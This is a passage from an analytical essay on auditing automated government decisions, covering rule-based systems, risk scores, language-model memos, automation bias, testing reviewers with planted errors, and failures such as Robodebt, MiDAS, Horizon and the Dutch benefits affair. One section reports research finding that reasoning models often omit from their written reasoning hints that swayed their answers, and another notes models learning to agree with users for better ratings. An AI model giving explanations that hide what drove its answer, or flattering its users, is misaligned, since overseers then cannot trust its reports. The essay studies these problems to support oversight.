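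Only some programs count as rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, federal law exempts rules about an agency's own organisation or procedure from public consultation, and courts examine whether a measure binds officials in practice. An agency might therefore have to consult the public about a compulsory tool that makes it harder for officials to reach a different, equally lawful decision, even if the tool never orders them to do anything.

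### One claim through three systems

In an invented example, a shop worker who earns €1,450 a month applies for help with her rent. Her brother, who earns €700, is registered at her address but sleeps there only two or three nights a week. The statute grants the benefit to households with an income below €1,600 and counts everyone who lives permanently in the home. The office refuses her claim. An auditor's options depend on whether the refusal came from a written rule, a learned risk score or a memo by a language model.

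| | Written rule | Learned risk score | Language model's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruct** | The condition that failed and the figures behind it | The inputs, the version of the model and the arithmetic, but usually no condition in words | The documents and instructions that went in, and the text that came out |
| **Rerun** | Same result each time | Normally the same score, if the office kept that version | Possibly a different memo each time, so the auditor needs many runs |
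| **Test** | Compare the condition with the statute and list everyone it affected | Change the inputs, and compare scores with the results of investigations | Remove the stated reason from the file and see whether the recommendation changes |

The written rule is the easiest to check. The program added €1,450 and €700, got €2,150 and refused the claim. The auditor finds that the programmer counted everyone registered at the address, because the office had data on registrations but none on where people slept. As in Citron's argument, the programmer replaced the statute's condition with a different one. Without the brother's income the claim succeeds, and the auditor can search for every other household that lost money for the same reason.

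Suppose instead that the office investigates any claim with a fraud score above 0.75 and refuses it if the claimant doesn't send further documents in time. The woman's claim scored 0.81, and she missed the deadline. The auditor scores the claim again with altered inputs. With no second adult at the address and no recent move, the score is 0.20. A recent move alone raises it to 0.25 and a second adult alone to 0.26, but the two together raise it to 0.81.

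A letter could accurately give either the move or the brother as the reason, because the claim would have passed if either factor had been absent. Lenders use methods that divide a credit score among its inputs, but a joint effect like this one has no natural division, so any method must split it by convention.

With two yes-or-no inputs, the auditor can see the whole pattern in four runs. With forty, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. The auditor can still test this woman's claim by changing a few inputs at a time, but can't try every combination to find out how the model treats everyone else. These tests also don't show whether the suspicion was justified. For that, the auditor needs to know how many people with the same combination had committed fraud, which is hard to establish because investigators mostly find fraud among the people they choose to investigate.

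The memo creates a different problem because it looks like what the auditor needs. It recommends refusal on the grounds that the claimant's letter describes her brother as an occasional guest, while the tenancy agreement names him as an occupant. The auditor can check both documents and find that the memo describes them correctly, but the contradiction may not have led to the recommendation.

Developers usually train language models to give answers that are correct and that people rate highly. Neither standard tests whether a model's explanation matches the calculation inside the model, so a model can meet both with an explanation that leaves out something that influenced the answer.

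Chen and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The hint might be a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or data attached to the question that contained the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't simply a result of brevity.

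In the rent case, a caseworker's old note that the claimant "seems evasive" could have the same effect as the hint. The percentages don't apply to a benefits office, because the researchers planted the hints in exam questions and both models have since had successors. Written reasoning may also be more informative for hard problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps.

The auditor can test the memo without trusting it. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 41 of 50 runs on the original file. The auditor then removes the contradiction from the tenancy agreement and runs the file another 50 times. If only 6 runs now end in refusal, the contradiction probably mattered. If 39 still do, something else in the file is responsible, and the auditor can remove the caseworker's note next. This test requires the original documents and instructions, and access to the same version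 of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

### Whether officials are easier to inspect

An auditor could not have run this test on the Dutch official who saw the student's car, because the official could not forget the car and judge the application afresh. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, use this difference to argue in favour of software. People who discriminate may hide their motives or be unaware of them, so a court has to infer them from indirect evidence. With an algorithm, the court can examine the data, the outcome the designers chose to predict, and what happens when a claimant's characteristics change. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the law must make designers keep these materials and let investigators see them.

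Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, draw on American administrative law to distinguish public access to what the government is doing from an explanation of why it acts. They argue that an agency can give an adequate explanation without tracing every calculation inside a model, by stating the model's purpose, describing its design and showing that it works as intended. That may well satisfy a court reviewing the decision to use the model. But it gives the woman in the rent example little basis for challenging the decision in her own case, because a model that is right about 95% of claimants may still be wrong about her.

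Farrell and his co-authors compare AI with institutions. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies all process more information than any person could grasp, and they do it by discarding most of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the results "coarse-grainings", simplified pictures that keep only some features of a complex reality, such as prices and census categories. On this view, language models are a new technology of the same general kind.

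Such simplifications could hide abuses long before computers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against a technical-looking system whose unfairness was hard to explain.

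This is a good answer to Harari's comparison between people and horses. If nobody has ever understood how prices arise across an entire economy, AI can hardly take that understanding away. It is a weaker answer to the woman's complaint about her rent, because a public office usually owes a claimant reasons for a refusal, whereas nobody is owed an explanation for the price of wheat. The essay also gives reason to worry about unusual claimants, since statistical models gain accuracy in common situations by losing it in rare ones, and they may give no sign that a case is unlike those in their training data.

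Farrell and his co-authors also don't assume that AI will favour officials over those who supervise them. Senior officials might use language models to see what their subordinates are doing, but the subordinates might learn to write documents that produce flattering summaries. They give the example of Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

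Human officials are still easier to oversee than software in some ways. A court can question them under oath, compare their answers with those of colleagues, and punish them for lying. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability depends on people being sensitive to penalties. People care about losing their freedom, rank or income, which software doesn't have. Automation doesn't rule out such questioning in every case, because a court can still question the people who chose a fraud threshold or wrote a model's instructions. Officials can also defend themselves by saying they followed the rules, since bureaucracies traditionally attach little blame to people who did.

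Officials can also object. Schmitz and Bryson draw on research suggesting that public services benefit from the different moral outlooks of their staff, some of whom will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. Identical systems in many offices would reduce that variety. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) describe what can happen when nobody can object. Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits to disabled residents with an algorithm that determined how much care they needed. The system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", a mistake that a nurse in the same room would have been unlikely to make.

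Differences between officials also affect what happens after a mistake. Suppose an office receives 100,000 valid claims. Its officials would refuse 5% of them, or 5,000, while a model would refuse 2%, or 2,000. Everyone who is refused applies again. If each claim goes to a different official whose errors are independent of the first one's, 250 people are refused again (5% of 5,000). The model, given the same files and the same settings, refuses the same 2,000 people again. Real officials share training, guidance and prejudices, so they would probably refuse more than 250, but a second review by a different official is still much more useful than one by the same model.

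Uniform errors are easier to correct once somebody finds them, because a single repair could help all 2,000 claimants, while 5,000 separate misjudgements may have no common cause to remove. But someone still has to make the repair. The Denver Post reported in May 2005 that Colorado's system was wrongly cutting off cancer patients, and according to Citron, the state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

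## Testing whether the official who signs still decides

An auditor who can explain a refusal may still not know whether the software or the official decided it. The second proposition holds if the official's approval makes no difference to the outcome. To test this, the auditor needs to know what the official saw, how often the official disagreed with the software, and whether those disagreements were right.

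### How a draft can settle the outcome

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how officials can lose control of decisions while keeping the right to make them. Whoever selects and orders the evidence and writes the draft can determine the result, because approving a finished draft takes much less work than going back to the records. Niu calls this a "verification gap", in which officials approve more than they can check.

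Suppose the shop worker who applied for help with her rent has 40 documents in her file. The software picks the six it ranks as most relevant, including a tenancy agreement that names her brother as an occupant, and drafts a refusal. A neighbour's letter explaining that he doesn't live there permanently ranks ninth, so the official doesn't see it. Every sentence in the draft is true. The official is allowed to open the other 34 documents but has only two minutes to spend on the case.

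Niu matches each of three models from the history of imperial China with a feature of current software. At the Qin court in the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed and others kept quiet. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and the court became too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this with language models, which may learn to agree with users because agreement earns better ratings. The comparison is loose because the benefits official never sees the evidence, whereas the emperor could see the deer and laughed at the mistake. The emperor's loss was of advisers who would tell him the truth.

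The Tang model fits the missing letter better. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors wanted to send military orders faster, so they had eunuchs of the inner court carry them. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports first and hold others back. In Niu's example, a famine report that arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign can't affect his decision, even if nobody has falsified it. The modern counterpart is a program that searches an archive and passes only the highest-ranked documents to a language model.

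The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself, which left him with more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began to attach slips with proposed replies, which the emperor approved or rewrote in red ink. According to the dynasty's official history, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Niu sees the same arrangement in an office where a language model drafts and an official signs. But the record would look the same if experienced secretaries had proposed only what they expected the emperor to want, so we can't tell from a very high approval rate who was in charge.

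### Niu's test across ten countries

Niu also looks for statistical evidence of the mechanism. If digitised administrations deal with their failures internally, fewer of those failures should become public. The data cover ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu records whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, has at least one entry, and compares this with the country's score for online public services in a United Nations index the year before. Niu follows each country over time and allows for a trend common to all ten. Using the previous year's score leaves 80 country-years to analyse.

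More digitised administration was associated with a lower chance of any recorded failure. The coefficient is −1.004 (standard error 0.498), so a rise of 0.1 in a country's score on the UN index, which runs from 0 to 1, corresponds to a chance of failure about 10 percentage points lower. With only ten countries, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.13 to +0.12, which includes the possibility of no relationship.

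Niu's second calculation, a logistic regression, gave a somewhat clearer negative result. It could use only the six countries that had recorded failures in some years and none in others, which left 48 observations. Niu found no clear link between digitisation and incidents per million inhabitants.

Niu grants that the pattern would look the same if highly digitised states were safer, because they may find and fix faults before anyone complains. But Niu also points to harm that built up in such states for a long time with little publicity, as in Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts. A few known scandals can't show which explanation accounts for the pattern across all ten countries.

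The test is also only indirect evidence of whether officials still decide. The database counts failures at private companies as well as in governments. A score for online services is a poor guide to who drafts decisions or how closely officials read them. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 country-years contain fewer than 80 independent readings. Experiments and office records provide much more direct evidence.

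### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation and similar settings long before today's AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of error from that research. People overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and they followed wrong advice. The report also finds evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result.

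*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes two medical experiments. In one, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. In the other, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they were less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An office that adds short explanations to help its reviewers may therefore make them worse at finding mistakes.

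However, some experiments on public-sector decisions have found no general tendency to defer to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They found no automation bias. In a second study, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. In a separate survey experiment, 124 street-level police officers also did not defer to the algorithm in general, but were likely to trust advice that confirmed what they already believed.

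These findings count against the simplest version of the second proposition, because people who choose which advice to follow are still deciding something. They also mean that review may protect some claimants less than others. An office could catch a respectable share of errors overall and still miss most of those that affect one group.

People may also reject advice that they should have accepted. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the general public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience may have helped them resist bad advice, but did not seem to help them as much in accepting good advice. The 9% is 143 cases out of the whole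 sample, so finding the share of wrong advice that people failed to catch would require knowing how often the advice was wrong.

Reviewers may also care about something other than accuracy. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and one not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. They may have been exercising real judgement, but it would do little to help a rejected applicant.

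A language model changes the official's task because it supplies finished text rather than a score. Niu argues that readers treat fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case from 2023, a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu also cites a 2024 study in which leading legal research tools produced false output roughly 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools may have improved since, and the figures don't show how many of the errors a careful lawyer would have caught. We don't yet know whether officials miss more errors in a fluent draft than in a score, but an office that uses both could test this on its own staff.

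### How often officials overrule

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information including age, gender, disability and interview answers. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and about a third of people were put in the one that received little help in practice. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode the program in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

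Clerks rarely overruled the program, but in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% thought it should change. An auditor who read only the override statistics could easily have concluded that the clerks agreed with the program, when they were in fact under pressure to follow it.

The same statistics may also have understated how much clerks decided. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a German research institute, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. Clerks also had to match each person's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 options. A clerk who picked an option to get a certain result would have decided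 the case without overriding the computer, much as Colorado's caseworkers did with fictitious data. Logs of changed inputs are therefore as important as logs of overruled results.

Training clerks to be more sceptical would probably not have been enough. *How context matters* (2025), an article in the Journal of European Social Policy, uses the Polish case to examine whether front-line staff can oversee automated systems. It identifies factors in policy, organisation, professional practice and technology that shape their oversight. After criticism from the state audit office and a Constitutional Court ruling in 2018, the Polish government moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

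Spanish police agreed almost as often with VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that they followed it in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That rate would be reassuring if VioGén was wrong in 5% of cases and the police rejected exactly those. If they rejected assessments at random, they would have caught only 1 in 20 errors.

### What reviewers catch

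Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals a day and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones, they correct 15 and let 35 stand. Over 250 working days, that adds up to 8,750 wrong decisions.

The reviewers will also overrule some correct proposals. If they overrule 2% of the 950 correct proposals, they add 19 wrong decisions. The office then issues 54 wrong decisions a day (35 + 19), compared with 50 without review. Its overrule rate is 3.4%, more than three times the Polish rate, so its reviewers might appear careful. With these figures, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if officials overrule fewer than about 1.6% of the correct proposals (15 of 950).

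Time limits what reviewers can check. Five reviewers who each work seven hours have 2.1 minutes for each of 1,000 proposals. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the office needs 48 reviewers, which may cost more than the software saved.

An office can't read its catch rate from its own files, because it doesn't know which of the decisions it let through were wrong. An auditor can measure the rate by planting errors. Security services already do something similar with X-ray screening. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener immediately whether they missed one. For a benefits office, the test could work as follows:

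1. Collect errors that appeals and complaints have exposed, and build test files containing errors of the same kinds.
2. Add the files to the reviewers' normal work a few at a time, without marking them.
3. Record whether the reviewer rejects the proposal, and for what reason.
4. Include some files in which specialists have confirmed that the proposal is correct, to measure how often reviewers overrule wrongly.
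5. Withdraw every test file before the office acts on it.

If reviewers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. Reviewers would then miss between 32 and 38 of the 50 real errors a day. With only 50 planted errors, the margin would be about 13 points. The formula assumes the results are independent. If four people split the 200 files equally, one careless person affects 50 results, and the true margin is wider.

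The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when the system they monitor rarely fails, so planting errors too quickly can distort the test's result. Planting all 200 in one day would raise the share of wrong proposals from 5% to about 21% (250 of 1,200), and reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder for the next one. Planting two a day over 100 working days would keep the share close to 5%.

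The choice of errors can distort it even more. Suppose 100 of the planted errors are contradictions between documents that the reviewer sees, and in the other 100 the software has left out the decisive document, as it did with the neighbour's letter. If reviewers catch 55 of the contradictions and 5 of the omissions, the catch rate is still 30%, but the office has hardly any protection against the failure that Niu describes. Reading the draft more carefully would not help much, because nothing in it suggests that a document is missing.

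Niu proposes that the software record which documents it found but excluded and which passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each. An auditor could then see whether the software regularly leaves out letters from neighbours, for instance, without needing to see inside the model.

The auditor can test for the selective trust that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found by planting the same errors in two sets of files that differ only in the claimants' names. If each set has 100 files and officials catch about 30% of the errors, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points between the sets could easily be chance. The auditor can also have officials record their own decisions before they see the software's proposals, then count how often they change their minds and how often the change is for the better.

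### Signs of nominal review

Planting errors can take months, but an auditor can use an office's ordinary records to decide where to start. Each of the warning signs below also has a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officials spend only seconds on each case | The cases are simple | Time an experienced official who checks the same files in full |
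| They almost never overrule | The system is rarely wrong | Plant errors, and ask staff anonymously which results they would have changed |
| They never open the original documents | The summary contains everything they need | Compare a random sample of summaries with the originals |
| Approval takes one click, but overruling needs a manager's consent | The office wants to control exceptions | Require a reason for both, and see whether officials overrule more often |
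| Managers set targets for the number of cases closed | The office has a backlog | Compare planted-error results from busy and quiet weeks |

According to research cited by the EDPS, officials need four things to review a system effectively: a means of overriding it, enough information to evaluate its output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that suit the role. A means of overriding is easy to confirm by looking at the screen, but Poland's clerks had one and still lacked the time and freedom to use it. The EDPS has also published a practical checklist for EU institutions, and *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, recommends it to other organisations.

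### Whether the law should require human review

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. People can't reliably do the checking these rules require, so the rules create a false sense of security. They can make a faulty system look legitimate, and they reduce the accountability of the vendors who sell it and the policymakers who adopt it. Niu borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the official who has to do this checking, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

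Green argues that more discretion would not solve the problem. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it and may bring racial biases of their own. American judges regularly depart from such advice, typically with harmful results. The office with 54 wrong decisions a day fits this argument. Its minister can truthfully tell parliament that an official approves every decision, although the review adds more errors than it removes.

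Green's evidence covers how people behaved under particular arrangements, and those arrangements can change. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on decisions that people make when algorithmic scores are wrong, cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. Complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely on the software too much. According to the EDPS, people also show less automation bias if their training has exposed them to the system's failures. The West Point result is consistent with this, though cadets differ from the general public in more than their training.

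This is reasonable evidence that review can work better than it did in Poland, but weaker evidence that it reduces the number of wrong decisions, because officials who have learned to distrust a system may also reject more of its correct proposals. Before relying on review as a safeguard, an office should know what share of wrong proposals its reviewers catch and what share of correct ones they overrule.

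An office can also limit the number of cases it asks officials to review. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily proposals are refusals, and officials review only those. The same five people then have 21 minutes for each case, enough for the 20-minute check. If they wrongly overrule a refusal, the office pays somebody who wasn't entitled to the money, which is usually less serious than leaving a family unable to pay its rent.

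The 900 approvals would go out without review, so the office would have to check a random sample afterwards. The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after the office has acted, and that people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake in their case. Finding the error late does less harm after a wrong approval than after a wrong refusal, unless the office then demands back money the family has already spent.

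## How failures in automated public administration stayed hidden

An office that never measures how many errors its reviewers catch may still learn about errors from a newspaper or a court. Four well-documented failures show how long that can take: Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts; the Dutch childcare benefits affair; MiDAS, which decided unemployment claims in the US state of Michigan; and Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software. They are relevant to the first half of the fourth proposition, that nobody notices in time.

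"Nobody" is too strong for any of the four cases, since people who received a false demand for money usually knew something was wrong. The important dates are when someone inside the institution had reason to know, when the public learned, and when the harm stopped. These can be many years apart.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office held a figure for the whole year. *Operation Myrtleford*, a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), describes how Robodebt's software divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the software counted the difference as undeclared income. The department then invited the person to prove otherwise,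 and demanded repayment from those who could not.

For example, a casual worker earns A$2,600 in each of 10 fortnights and nothing in the other 16. She claims benefit only for the 16 fortnights without work, and truthfully reports no income for them. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The software therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight she claimed, a total of A$16,000, although she earned nothing in those fortnights.

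Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced her benefit by A$425. The department concludes that it overpaid her by that amount in each of 16 fortnights and asks her to repay A$6,800, although she owes nothing.

Some obvious checks would have missed this. Her annual total is correct to the dollar, so a comparison with the tax office's records shows no discrepancy. A trial on people with steady salaries would also have revealed no problem, because their average is what they earn each fortnight. The errors affected people with irregular work, who are more likely to need a benefit between jobs. The scheme also reviewed income from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job they held five years earlier.

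### What officials knew

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, described the scheme's main features in June 2014 and identified no legal obstacle. The Department of Social Services asked for its own legal advice and, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The broadcaster SBS reported that a former director at that department later called the advice "black and white".

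The advice did not reach the ministers who approved the scheme. The scheme went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 in one of 51 budget proposals on social services, and that proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a senior official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

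By the end of 2016 people were complaining publicly that the debts were wrong and possibly unlawful. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later established how officials responded. At a meeting in January 2017, a senior official from Social Services failed to tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman eventually received that advice together with a newer, more favourable opinion, which was wrong and which a lawyer had written under pressure. Officials falsely explained the difference by saying that the scheme had changed since 2014. They also withheld the instructions for the older advice, which would have shown that it had not.

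In April 2017, after public criticism of Robodebt had begun, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. It continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that it did not comply. The scheme ran for longer after the criticism began than before it.

The Anti-Corruption Commission found that both the official who misled the Ombudsman and the one from 2015 had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people. It referred neither official for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made during the investigation. In-house lawyers also bear some responsibility. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the legal teams of both departments "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*).

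The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes Holmes's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". To reach that verdict, she had the government produce over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Few claimants could have gathered that much evidence on their own.

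The late disclosure also affected compensation. The scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, SBS reports. Justice Murphy (2021) approved a settlement of their class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, and claimants received about A$112 million in 2022. After seeing further evidence, some claimants concluded that the settlement was unfair and appealed, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

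The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government will pay A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, according to The New Daily (2026), or an average of A$3,800 each. The newspaper puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme recovered.

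### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether they had committed fraud. MiDAS's designers intended it to work without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan, a local news organisation. Innocent people received demands for tens of thousands of dollars.

A television station had already been reporting on these mistakes for a year when the state's Auditor General criticised the system in April 2016, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency had announced in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the computer's findings. The auditor wanted the agency to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them of fraud.

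In December 2016 Michigan released a review of past unemployment fraud cases. In the cases the computer had decided, 93% of the findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). Congressman Sander Levin called the error rate "outrageous" and demanded a review of every automated case (Michigan Public, 2016). In May 2017 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was reviewing about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The two percentages describe different sets of cases, so neither is an error rate for the whole system.

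A manager could have monitored the overall accuracy of such a system and seen nothing alarming. Suppose a computer handles 1,000,000 claims and accuses 20,000 people of fraud. If 93% of the accusations are false, it has accused 18,600 innocent people. That is less than 2% of all claims, so if the computer handles the rest properly, the agency can report that it is right 98% of the time. An overseer needs to ask specifically for the error rate among accusations.

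Michigan also had audits, but even a careful audit can examine something other than an institution's worst fault. The Associated Press counted at least five audits since 2011 that criticized the agency. The one it reported on in January 2017 faulted the agency for failing to take delinquent employers to court and for registering claims against employers in counties where they owned no property.

Bridge Michigan reports that the system wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. The state settled a class action for US$20 million in autumn 2022, which would be US$500 for each of them before legal costs. Replacing the software costs more, at US$78 million.

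### The Dutch affair and the Post Office

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance. If it later suspected fraud or found a small mistake in the paperwork, it could demand the whole amount back, often tens of thousands of euros. A learned model helped to select applications for checks, and one of the factors in it was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. (This model was separate from SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020.)

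A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the Dutch government repeated this finding in a later letter to parliament. A second inquiry examined why it had happened. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), its February 2024 report to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, blames all three branches of the state. The recipient of the report said in a speech that there had been warning signs but nobody had acted on them, and that parents who fought the system had practically no chance from the start (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

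According to the broadcaster EO, the committee found that the lower house was partly responsible, because it had failed in its duties and passed bad laws that produced the harsh policy. "Opacity" describes this failure poorly, because a legislature that has ordered harsh treatment needs to change the law rather than learn more about the software.

The Post Office's Horizon software recorded what each branch sold and calculated how much money should be there. If a branch had less, the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran it had to make up the difference. Bugs made Horizon report shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office treated them as debts or theft. From about 2000, sub-postmasters reported shortfalls they couldn't explain. The magazine Computer Weekly published several of their stories in 2009, but the High Court did not rule on the software's faults until 2019.

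Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry into the scandal, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that "a number of senior" people at the Post Office had known of bugs in the original version of Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes him. He was also satisfied that less senior employees knew or should have known that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. By then the inquiry had sat for 226 days and heard 298 witnesses, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*.

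More than 1,000 people were prosecuted in the Post Office Horizon scandal, and at least 13 deaths by suicide may be connected with it. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* also reports that over 10,000 people are seeking redress, so a count of prosecutions alone would have missed about nine in ten of them. Williams, the inquiry's chair, criticised the Post Office and its lawyers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to claims. His recommendations in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* include a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by public bodies.

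| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the software did** | Spread annual income evenly over 26 fortnights | Scored applications for risk | Decided eligibility and fraud | Calculated what each branch should hold |
| **Main overseers** | Cabinet, Ombudsman | Parliament, ministers, courts | State auditor, legislature | Post Office board, ministers |
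| **First internal warning** | November 2014, before the launch | By 2017, from a legal adviser | Not established | About 2000, from sub-postmasters |
| **Public learned** | Late 2016 | 2017–2018 | 2015 | 2009 |
| **Who exposed it** | Recipients and the press, then a royal commission | Parents, their lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | Claimants and local television, then auditors | Sub-postmasters and the trade press, then the High Court |
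| **People harmed** | Nearly 400,000 paid | Tens of thousands of parents | About 40,000 | Over 10,000 seek redress |
| **How long it ran** | 2015–2019 | About 2005–2019 | 2013–2015 | Prosecutions from about 1999 to 2015 |

Publicity did not stop any of these systems immediately. Michigan reacted fastest, within about a year of the first television reports, perhaps because the agency could add a human check without admitting that its past decisions were unlawful. Robodebt continued for almost three years after the criticism began. In the Post Office case, the High Court's ruling came a decade after the first press reports.

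### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

None of these four systems used a language model. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the American cost-cutting body, used one in 2025 to select grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books and museum projects. More than 1,400 grants worth over US$100 million were cancelled that April. The recipients sued, and the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour in May 2026.

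The ruling by McMahon (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes the procedure. NEH staff had already rated grants from the Biden years for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few other subjects that the new president opposed. Justin Fox, one of two DOGE employees on the project, gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that the staff had marked as unconnected and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.

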